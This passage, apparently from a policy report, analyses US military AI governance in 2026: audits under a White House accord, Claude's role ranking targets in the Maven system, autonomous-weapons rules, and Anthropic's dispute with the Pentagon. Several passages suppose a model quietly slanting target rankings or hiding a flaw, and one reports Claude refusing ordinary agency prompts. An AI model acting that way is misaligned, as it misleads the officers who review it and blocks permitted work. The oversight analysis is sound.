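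The federal exclusion was among the exemptions added to the bill by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis. A state has little power over the country's armed forces, which partly explains the exclusion. But a Californian company's assessment of its own model is not a federal activity, and the state could have required the company to consider military use. The contract clause goes further, because it lets the Pentagon and a developer agree to set aside parts of the law. They would have to do so expressly, or nearly so, because a contract that doesn't mention safety reports does not strictly conflict with a duty to publish them.

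The Act's civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the 2025 contracts, each worth up to $200 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Act does not require an outside audit. A company's framework only has to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

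On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise of outside audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord sets out four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes and paraphrases it at length.

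The company first monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

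A sale to the Pentagon is a deployment, so on a natural reading the monitoring should include military versions. The account in webindia123 does not exclude them, but it also does not mention government customers, classified networks or altered models. A company could monitor only its public service and still believe it had complied. The named areas also cover some military risks more clearly than others. They plainly cover a model that breaks into a system it was supposed to leave alone, but only the general word "alignment" covers one that quietly slants intelligence assessments.

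Commentators disagree about how far the Accord commits anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. That reading is slightly too harsh, because the Accord closes by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this". But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the result as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

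The original document had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
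| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls are to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". It is unclear from the deadlines or that statement whether auditors will examine defence versions. An auditor without a security clearance could not inspect a model on a classified network, but could still test a copy that the developer had altered before delivery if the training data were unclassified and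 the developer provided the copy.

The task force following up the civilian safety agreement is well placed to ask for this. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversees its move to new models, is a vice chair. They could ask the companies to include defence versions in the minimum standards due in January. But they also represent the customers, and the Pentagon has insisted on deploying commercial models quickly and for all lawful purposes, so they have reasons not to add a test that could delay delivery.

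## A language model in targeting during the 2026 Iran campaign

In early 2026 the United States attacked Iran in Operation Epic Fury. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, chose targets with the help of Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Claude ranked targets inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir.

### What Claude did and what people decided

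Maven began in 2017 with image recognition. The platform now analyses intelligence data more broadly and helps staff evaluate what to strike, and Claude was one component of it. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure it credits to the Washington Post. The paper describes this tempo as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also cites Pentagon data, reported by Breaking Defense, that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

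The first figure counts targets that the system proposed and ranked, while the second counts attacks, and one target can be attacked several times. So the first figure does not mean that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. "Generate and prioritize" is also vague. Finding a target in raw intelligence is harder and riskier than sorting a list that planners drew up before the war, and the figure does not separate the two tasks.

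Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude approved a strike or launched a weapon. It proposed and ranked, and officers decided. How carefully they decided is much harder to establish, because the Pentagon has apparently not published:

- which version of Claude it used, and with what instructions or retraining;
- which steps Claude performed and which Maven's older software performed;
- how many people reviewed the proposals, and for how long;
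- how many proposals they rejected;
- what tests the combined system went through before the war.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so the time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. With 50 on duty around the clock, one person could spend over an hour on each target, but with five, only about seven minutes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book, *Project Maven*, for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would cut those times to about 14 minutes with 50 reviewers and 90 seconds with five.

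On the first day, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports speculation that Claude was involved. It also cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who replied that much more of the responsibility lay with Maven and the officials behind it. The school was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, but according to Baker, nobody had updated the information Maven used.

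If Baker is right, this was a simple error rather than misalignment, and it could have happened without a language model. But the people who approved the target did not catch it. An officer who sees precise coordinates and a military label has no obvious reason to doubt them, and a fast campaign does not leave enough time to check each entry against recent imagery.

### The rules in force at the time

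International humanitarian law applied to every strike, whatever software proposed it. The precautions it requires of an attacker include checking what a target is.

Biden's 2024 Framework for national security AI was also formally in force, because Trump did not rescind it until June. The Pentagon should therefore have followed the Framework's minimum practices for high-impact uses, including realistic testing, unless its chief AI officer waived them. It is not publicly known whether it did.

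By contrast, Kane and Chaudhry note, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release and set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. Anthropic's terms of use also applied, and led to a dispute between the company and the Pentagon.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they do not need that person's approval to engage a target. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

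The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the directive also does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy.

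The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that that phrase has never had a clear definition. There is a reasonable case for leaving it undefined, because a fixed standard would be too strict for some weapons or too loose for others. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act, while a drone searching a town for one vehicle has much longer. The drawback is that almost any arrangement that includes a person can meet the standard.

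An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put a version of this process into law. Before development, reviewers would check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stops or asks for further input. They would also check that the developers have accounted for risks to people and objects that are not targets, planned realistic tests and obtained a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, reviewers would check that the safeguards work, that lawyers have updated their review and that someone is monitoring for changes that could make the weapon fail.

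Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised defences that fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, to stop a sudden or massed attack. The 2023 revision made the policy easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to advise officials, but imposed no major new limits.

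The directive also requires testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to a summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Coons–Reed bill would require testing to be realistic, account for adversaries who adapt, and include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". It would also require further testing if a system changed after its first operational tests. These requirements would be useful for a language model, because testers would have a reason to try unusual cases in search of unanticipated behaviour, and a new version of the model would require further testing.

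### Why targeting software may fall outside it

The directive probably did not apply to Claude's work in Maven, because it covers weapon systems and Maven is planning software. Even if one counted Maven and the missile as a single system, that system would be semi-autonomous at most, because an officer selected each target before anything was fired. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review.

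NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. That is about right for AI that only advises people, but it is too broad as a general claim, since the directive plainly covers an autonomous weapon that uses AI to find its targets.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should stop drawing the line there and count the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The review would then cover the stage where much of the judgment now happens. The missile that hit the school presumably flew where it was sent, so a review of the missile would have found nothing wrong.

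Senior review of every tool commanders rely on, including weather forecasts, maps and databases, would be unworkable. The *HALO Act* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate, offers a narrower test based on what a system does. It would set safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" or courses of action. Claude's reported work closely fits that description, while a weather forecast does not. But the bill refers to weapon systems, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is not one.

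### Legal review of weapons

International humanitarian law provides a separate check. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

The reviewing lawyer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. The lawyer then applies the general rules, under which a weapon is unlawful if it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature or if nobody can aim it at a specific military target. The lawyer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use, and leaves the commander who orders each later attack to judge whether that attack is legal.

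It is unsettled whether a model inside planning software needs such a review. The word "weapon" does not fit it well, but "means or method of warfare" is wider, and a state could reasonably treat the use of a language model to select targets as a new method. Nothing forces a state to adopt this wider interpretation, however, so Rosen seems right that under current law a decision-support system would not necessarily go through review.

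A legal review might not achieve much anyway. It mainly tests whether forces can use a system lawfully, and software that only gives advice will nearly always pass because an officer can reject bad advice. A lawyer reviewing Maven would learn more by asking how often officers do reject bad advice, and whether they have the time and information to do so. Reviews also depend on a fairly stable design, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months.

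### Automation bias

Targeting software falls outside the rules for autonomous weapons because a person approves its recommendations, so it matters how well people review them. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when other evidence points against it.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, studied this with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. The people who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public rather than targeting officers, and the task was much simpler than reading a case for a strike. Still, the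 result suggests that a brief introduction to AI could increase over-trust before further training reduces it.

Language models may encourage more deference than older systems. Kane and Chaudhry argue that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and a priority order invite this. A fluent paragraph can hide the uncertainty that an image classifier shows when it gives a 62 percent match. Kane and Chaudhry also cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That range is not an error rate for Maven, because the models were older, the questions tested memory, and a model in Maven presumably works from intelligence that staff supply.

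A hypothetical example shows how deference to a model weakens a rule that requires human approval. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. If reviewers judge the targets independently and catch 80 percent of the mistakes, 10 wrong targets get through. If they have come to trust the model and catch only 20 percent, 40 get through. The headquarters has complied with the rule in both cases, because someone approved every target that got through.

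Misalignment would make this worse. If a model slanted its rankings in a plausible way, reviewers would have less and less reason to check them as the list grew. Reviewers also see only what the model shows them, so they could easily miss a reason for doubt that it left out.

Operators can also trust a model too little. Kane and Chaudhry warn that those who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. Both problems arise partly because an officer who has never seen where a model goes wrong cannot know which recommendations need checking. How much operators deferred to the model in Epic Fury is unknown, and the first figure to ask for would be the share of its recommendations they rejected. A very low share could mean that the model was excellent or that nobody was really checking, and it would take an independent review of a sample of targets to tell which.

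### The update ordered for September 2026

NSPM-11 required an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026 and a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon had apparently not publicly announced a new version by early December, so it is unclear whether it has issued one. The update may be late. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The 2023 text presumably remains in force until a replacement appears.

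The definition of a weapon system is the part to check in a new version, because an update could tighten or loosen the review of drones without affecting targeting software.

The answer will soon affect more weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

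### The Senate's defence bill

Congress may settle some of this by statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly.

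The committee kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It also listed what this requires in practice. The table shows how the main provisions would apply to a language model that ranks targets, assuming they cover it.

| Provision | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | Little, if officers already approve each target |
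| Means to intervene or terminate, with a fail-safe return to manual control | Staff could switch the model off, but would need enough trained people to work without it |
| Adequate monitoring data for those in control | Could show how often officers overrule the model |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Investigators could trace a bad target to an old database entry; a model's written reasons may not match how it reached its answer |
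| Tests in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries | Could expose failures that ordinary accuracy tests miss |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Could reveal a pattern that no single officer would notice |
| No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Applies whichever model the Pentagon uses |

The records and the repository are probably the most valuable additions, because they do not depend on the approving officer spotting the problem at the time. If a model's rankings were slanted, someone comparing several hundred of them later would be much more likely to notice than an officer approving one. But the repository would depend on people reporting near misses, and a reviewer who trusts the model will notice few. The testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has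 asked to cut by two-thirds.

The nuclear ban covers only the decision itself, so it is narrower than the clause in Biden's Framework. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

#### Whether it would cover Maven

The committee's provisions refer to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which seems broad enough to cover Claude's use in Maven. But the Coons–Reed bill, the main source for the provisions, never defines that term, and it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from its policy and reviews. That exemption could be read to cover all planning software, or only things like unarmed robots. The second reading makes better sense of the bill, because under the first its repeated references to AI capabilities would have very little effect. But a department under time pressure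 would find the first easier to adopt. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), likewise defines human responsibility with respect to a weapon system.

Other details of the Coons–Reed bill also fit targeting software poorly. The bill sorts weapons into two levels by how much their failure would endanger human life, but it sorts AI capabilities by whether they use protected personal data or whether their failure would severely affect their mission. A model that endangered civilians could reach the higher level on either of those grounds, but not because of the danger to civilians. The only extra duty the bill adds at that level is a privacy assessment.

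Under the same bill, an approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". The bill does not settle whether a version released a month later, or another company's model, could count as such a variant. During a conflict, the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, could also waive the updated legal review, for more than a year if necessary. An official would want the waiver during a campaign like Epic Fury, when a faulty model would do the most harm.

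Putting the rules in statute would still matter, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements and a Secretary of War can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say that Kelly's amendment, by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", effectively overrides Trump's order to update the directive. That somewhat overstates the conflict, because Trump ordered an update rather than the removal of humans, and the Pentagon could revise the directive freely within the law.

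#### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 11 June. Kelly voted against it despite his own amendment, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the administration's handling of the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists is the 23 July withdrawal of a motion to begin considering the bill.

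The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported the same day in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. That version orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. This would leave the content of the policy to the Pentagon, whereas the Senate committee's text would set much of it in law. The two chambers would have to agree on a single text before it could go to the president, and the Senate's AI provisions could change or disappear in the negotiations.

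## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

In early 2026, while US forces were using Claude in the campaign against Iran, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed what the armed forces could use it for. Anthropic wanted its terms to rule out two uses that the law did not clearly forbid. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose, blacklisted the company when it refused, and then had to defend that decision in two courts.

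### Limits that existed only on paper

A usage policy is a developer's terms on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Lin's summary of the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

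Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. On its public service, it can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, the monitoring software only records risk scores, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. If an officer had connected Claude to an unsupervised armed drone, the model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would probably have learned of the attempt only through press reports, if at all.

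The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contain no supply-chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026.

### From negotiation to blacklist

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which left Michael much less room to compromise.

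An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by asking a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the later appeal ruling at length. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

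On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. As Judge Lin later pointed out, the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

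Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis. The formal supply chain risk designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first applied to an American company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

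### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide, because they are accountable for military action and a software company is not. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold veto power over the department. Terms such as "lethal autonomous warfare" are also vague. That term might cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, and a captain should not have to consult a supplier's lawyers to know whether it does.

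Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but to a commander it would mean asking a company for permission during a battle.

This problem becomes more serious as an army depends more on a model. In the conceptual paper *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe how a supplier can shape military decisions without any bad intent. It can build refusals into a model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or withdraw it after staff have organised their work around it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but an army might not be able to wait.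 In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Wei and Shu propose making models easy to replace and having the state control the software around them. This would reduce dependence on every supplier, whereas blacklisting Anthropic removed only one.

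The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off now looks weak. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that the company would alter or shut off the model before or during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon deploys it, and the government did not rebut this. A week later Michael discussed only the risk from updates. A supplier could train a hidden flaw into its next version, but this risk applies to every supplier, and the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

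### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that Anthropic understood how its own models fail. In an email on 15 January, he said the company based its limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

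Anthropic argued that the law was written before AI made so much surveillance possible. An agency might, for example, lawfully hold location records, social media posts and purchase histories for a million people, but have too few analysts to read them. A model could combine these records into a profile of each person within days. Lawmakers had little reason to forbid this if they assumed that nobody could do it.

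Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued against the designation at the appeal hearing in May by saying that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The lawyer's argument is a good one against blacklisting, but it does not protect people from the two uses, because another supplier might accept them.

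### Reliability and use

The reliability argument is a technical safety claim, and a better model could make it false. In principle, engineers can test it for a particular model in a particular weapon by measuring how often the weapon picks the wrong target and how it behaves in unexpected conditions.

The claim also covers misalignment, at least partly. In describing the technology, Judge Lin notes that models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. A ban on autonomous weapons keeps a model out of the setting where people would find such behaviour hardest to stop. Anthropic's limit was therefore a crude safeguard that worked without anyone having to detect misalignment. But it did not cover ranking targets for an officer to approve, which is how US forces used Claude in Iran.

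The surveillance limit mainly concerns how the model is used. A more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier, so better test results would strengthen the case for the limit. Anthropic also raised a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but fixing that fault would not remove its main objection. The limits of surveillance are therefore a question for legislators and courts, although engineers can help settle whether a weapon is reliable enough.

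Anthropic did not keep the two arguments entirely separate. In an essay that January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism. That reason is political and would still apply however reliable the technology became. The Pentagon therefore had some grounds to suspect that it was negotiating over values as well as engineering, and that Anthropic might keep its weapons limit even if Claude passed every test.

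### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) explains the difference in its opening appeal brief. The table compares the cases.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
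| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Position in late 2026 | Set aside, with the government expected to appeal | In force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

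In California, Judge Lin held that section 3252 targets covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and skipped required steps. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Government lawyers had told the court that this designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. This exception was odd if the Pentagon feared a sabotaged model, because such a model could put flaws into the software it wrote.

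Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. He wrote that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not disagree with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are largely compatible on the statutes. They conflict on the facts, because the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views.

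Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts and does not apply to a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

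The court had not announced a decision on that request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse notes that the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon or requires the Pentagon to buy it. Vincent reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude on classified systems by early September, and that Michael expected to complete the move that month. The break did not extend across the whole government. According to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring.

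### NSPM-11's clauses on suppliers

In June 2026 Trump extended the Pentagon's position to other national security agencies through NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on national security AI. Its clauses on suppliers cover both control of a system and disagreements over policy.

Suppliers must not be able to switch off, weaken or significantly change a system in use without officials' knowledge and agreement. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes this as prior approval, so telling officials afterwards would not be enough.

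The memorandum, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can terminate "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract and may leave it liable for costs, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The word "repeatedly" should protect a company that objects once, but officials have to judge what counts as a pattern.

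The memorandum allows limited waivers for pressing needs. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* gives the NSA's use of Mythos as the apparent example. An agency can therefore keep using a model it badly needs even if the supplier is in a dispute with the government, so the termination rule is less of a threat to a company with no close rival.

Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the clauses could only have come from the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum does not change existing contracts by itself. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, said she was waiting to see how officials would turn it into a contract clause.

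### A dangerous fault found after delivery

Suppose a developer delivers a model to a military headquarters. Three weeks later, the developer tests the public version and finds that the model sometimes leaves civilian buildings out of its summaries of very long reports.

The developer could go back to an earlier version the same day on its own service, but it could change nothing directly on a closed military network. Anthropic already had no direct way to change Claude on such networks before NSPM-11. It cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it. The new clause matters more where the developer runs the model for the government as a cloud service, because the developer could otherwise withdraw it.

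The developer can still warn the customer, since a warning doesn't change the system. Officials then decide whether to stop using the model, restrict it or carry on. It makes sense for them to decide, because a sudden withdrawal during an operation could also lead to deaths. But the clause, as Nguyen summarises it, gives officials power over the fix without requiring them to act on a warning. A headquarters with no tested replacement could keep using the faulty model for weeks.

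The termination clause might also discourage companies from being frank about faults in their models. A company that reports a fault once is plainly helping. But if it advises the Pentagon to stop using the model for targeting, and repeats that advice a month later, an impatient official could take this as an attempt to restrict military use. That would be a poor reading of the memorandum, but the company would be risking a large contract.

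The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this problem somewhat worse. If motive is irrelevant under the 2018 law, the Pentagon could argue that a developer who retrains a model to refuse a dangerous task has manipulated the model to deny a function. Penalising a safety fix would be perverse, and the Pentagon might never try it, but the majority's reasoning does not clearly rule it out.

A good contract could remove much of the danger. It could require the developer to report serious faults within a day, name an official who must respond to them, require that an earlier version be kept ready, and state that safety warnings never count towards termination. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum guides the negotiating officials and that the result depends on the contract they write.

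### What the other suppliers accepted

By May 2026 at least seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed agreements with the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order applied to every contract for AI services, so these agreements are presumably all based on "any lawful use". Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later obtained. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

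If "safety layer" has its usual meaning, it is software that checks or blocks what a model does, whereas Anthropic's limits were promises by the customer. Such software can work even when the developer cannot see how the customer uses the model. But it may not detect whether an officer has really approved a strike, or whether a search of Americans' data is part of a lawful investigation. On a closed network, the customer might also be able to turn it off.

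Google had less to defend in such a negotiation because it had already dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Some employees disagreed with their companies' position. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court record compiled in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

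A clause that allows any lawful use excludes only unlawful ones, which offers little protection in the two areas Anthropic cared about, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite that policy itself. Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law permits too much of it. A supplier that signs the clause also accepts any later changes to the law and the policy, unless its contract provides otherwise.

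### What a contract can do without a public rule

A contract can set a limit while Congress is still debating one, and the developer can base that limit on detailed knowledge of a particular model. The contract can also require tests, records and fault reports not required by any statute. For a time, Anthropic's terms limited the classified use of a leading model in two ways that no legislature had.

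Those limits depended on the Pentagon's consent. When it changed supplier, Anthropic's terms no longer applied, and only the law, the Pentagon's own policies and any terms in the new contracts restricted the two uses. Even before that, Anthropic could not have detected a breach, and the people the limits protected probably could not have enforced them.

The Pentagon is right that the rules for autonomous weapons should not depend on whose model it buys. But that is also a reason not to let the department alone decide what "lawful" means. Nguyen asks whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and favours Congress. For surveillance, that seems clearly right. Congress could also require proof that a model is reliable enough to use in a weapon, but someone with access to both the model and the weapon would still have to run the tests.

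## Who tests models used by the military, and for what

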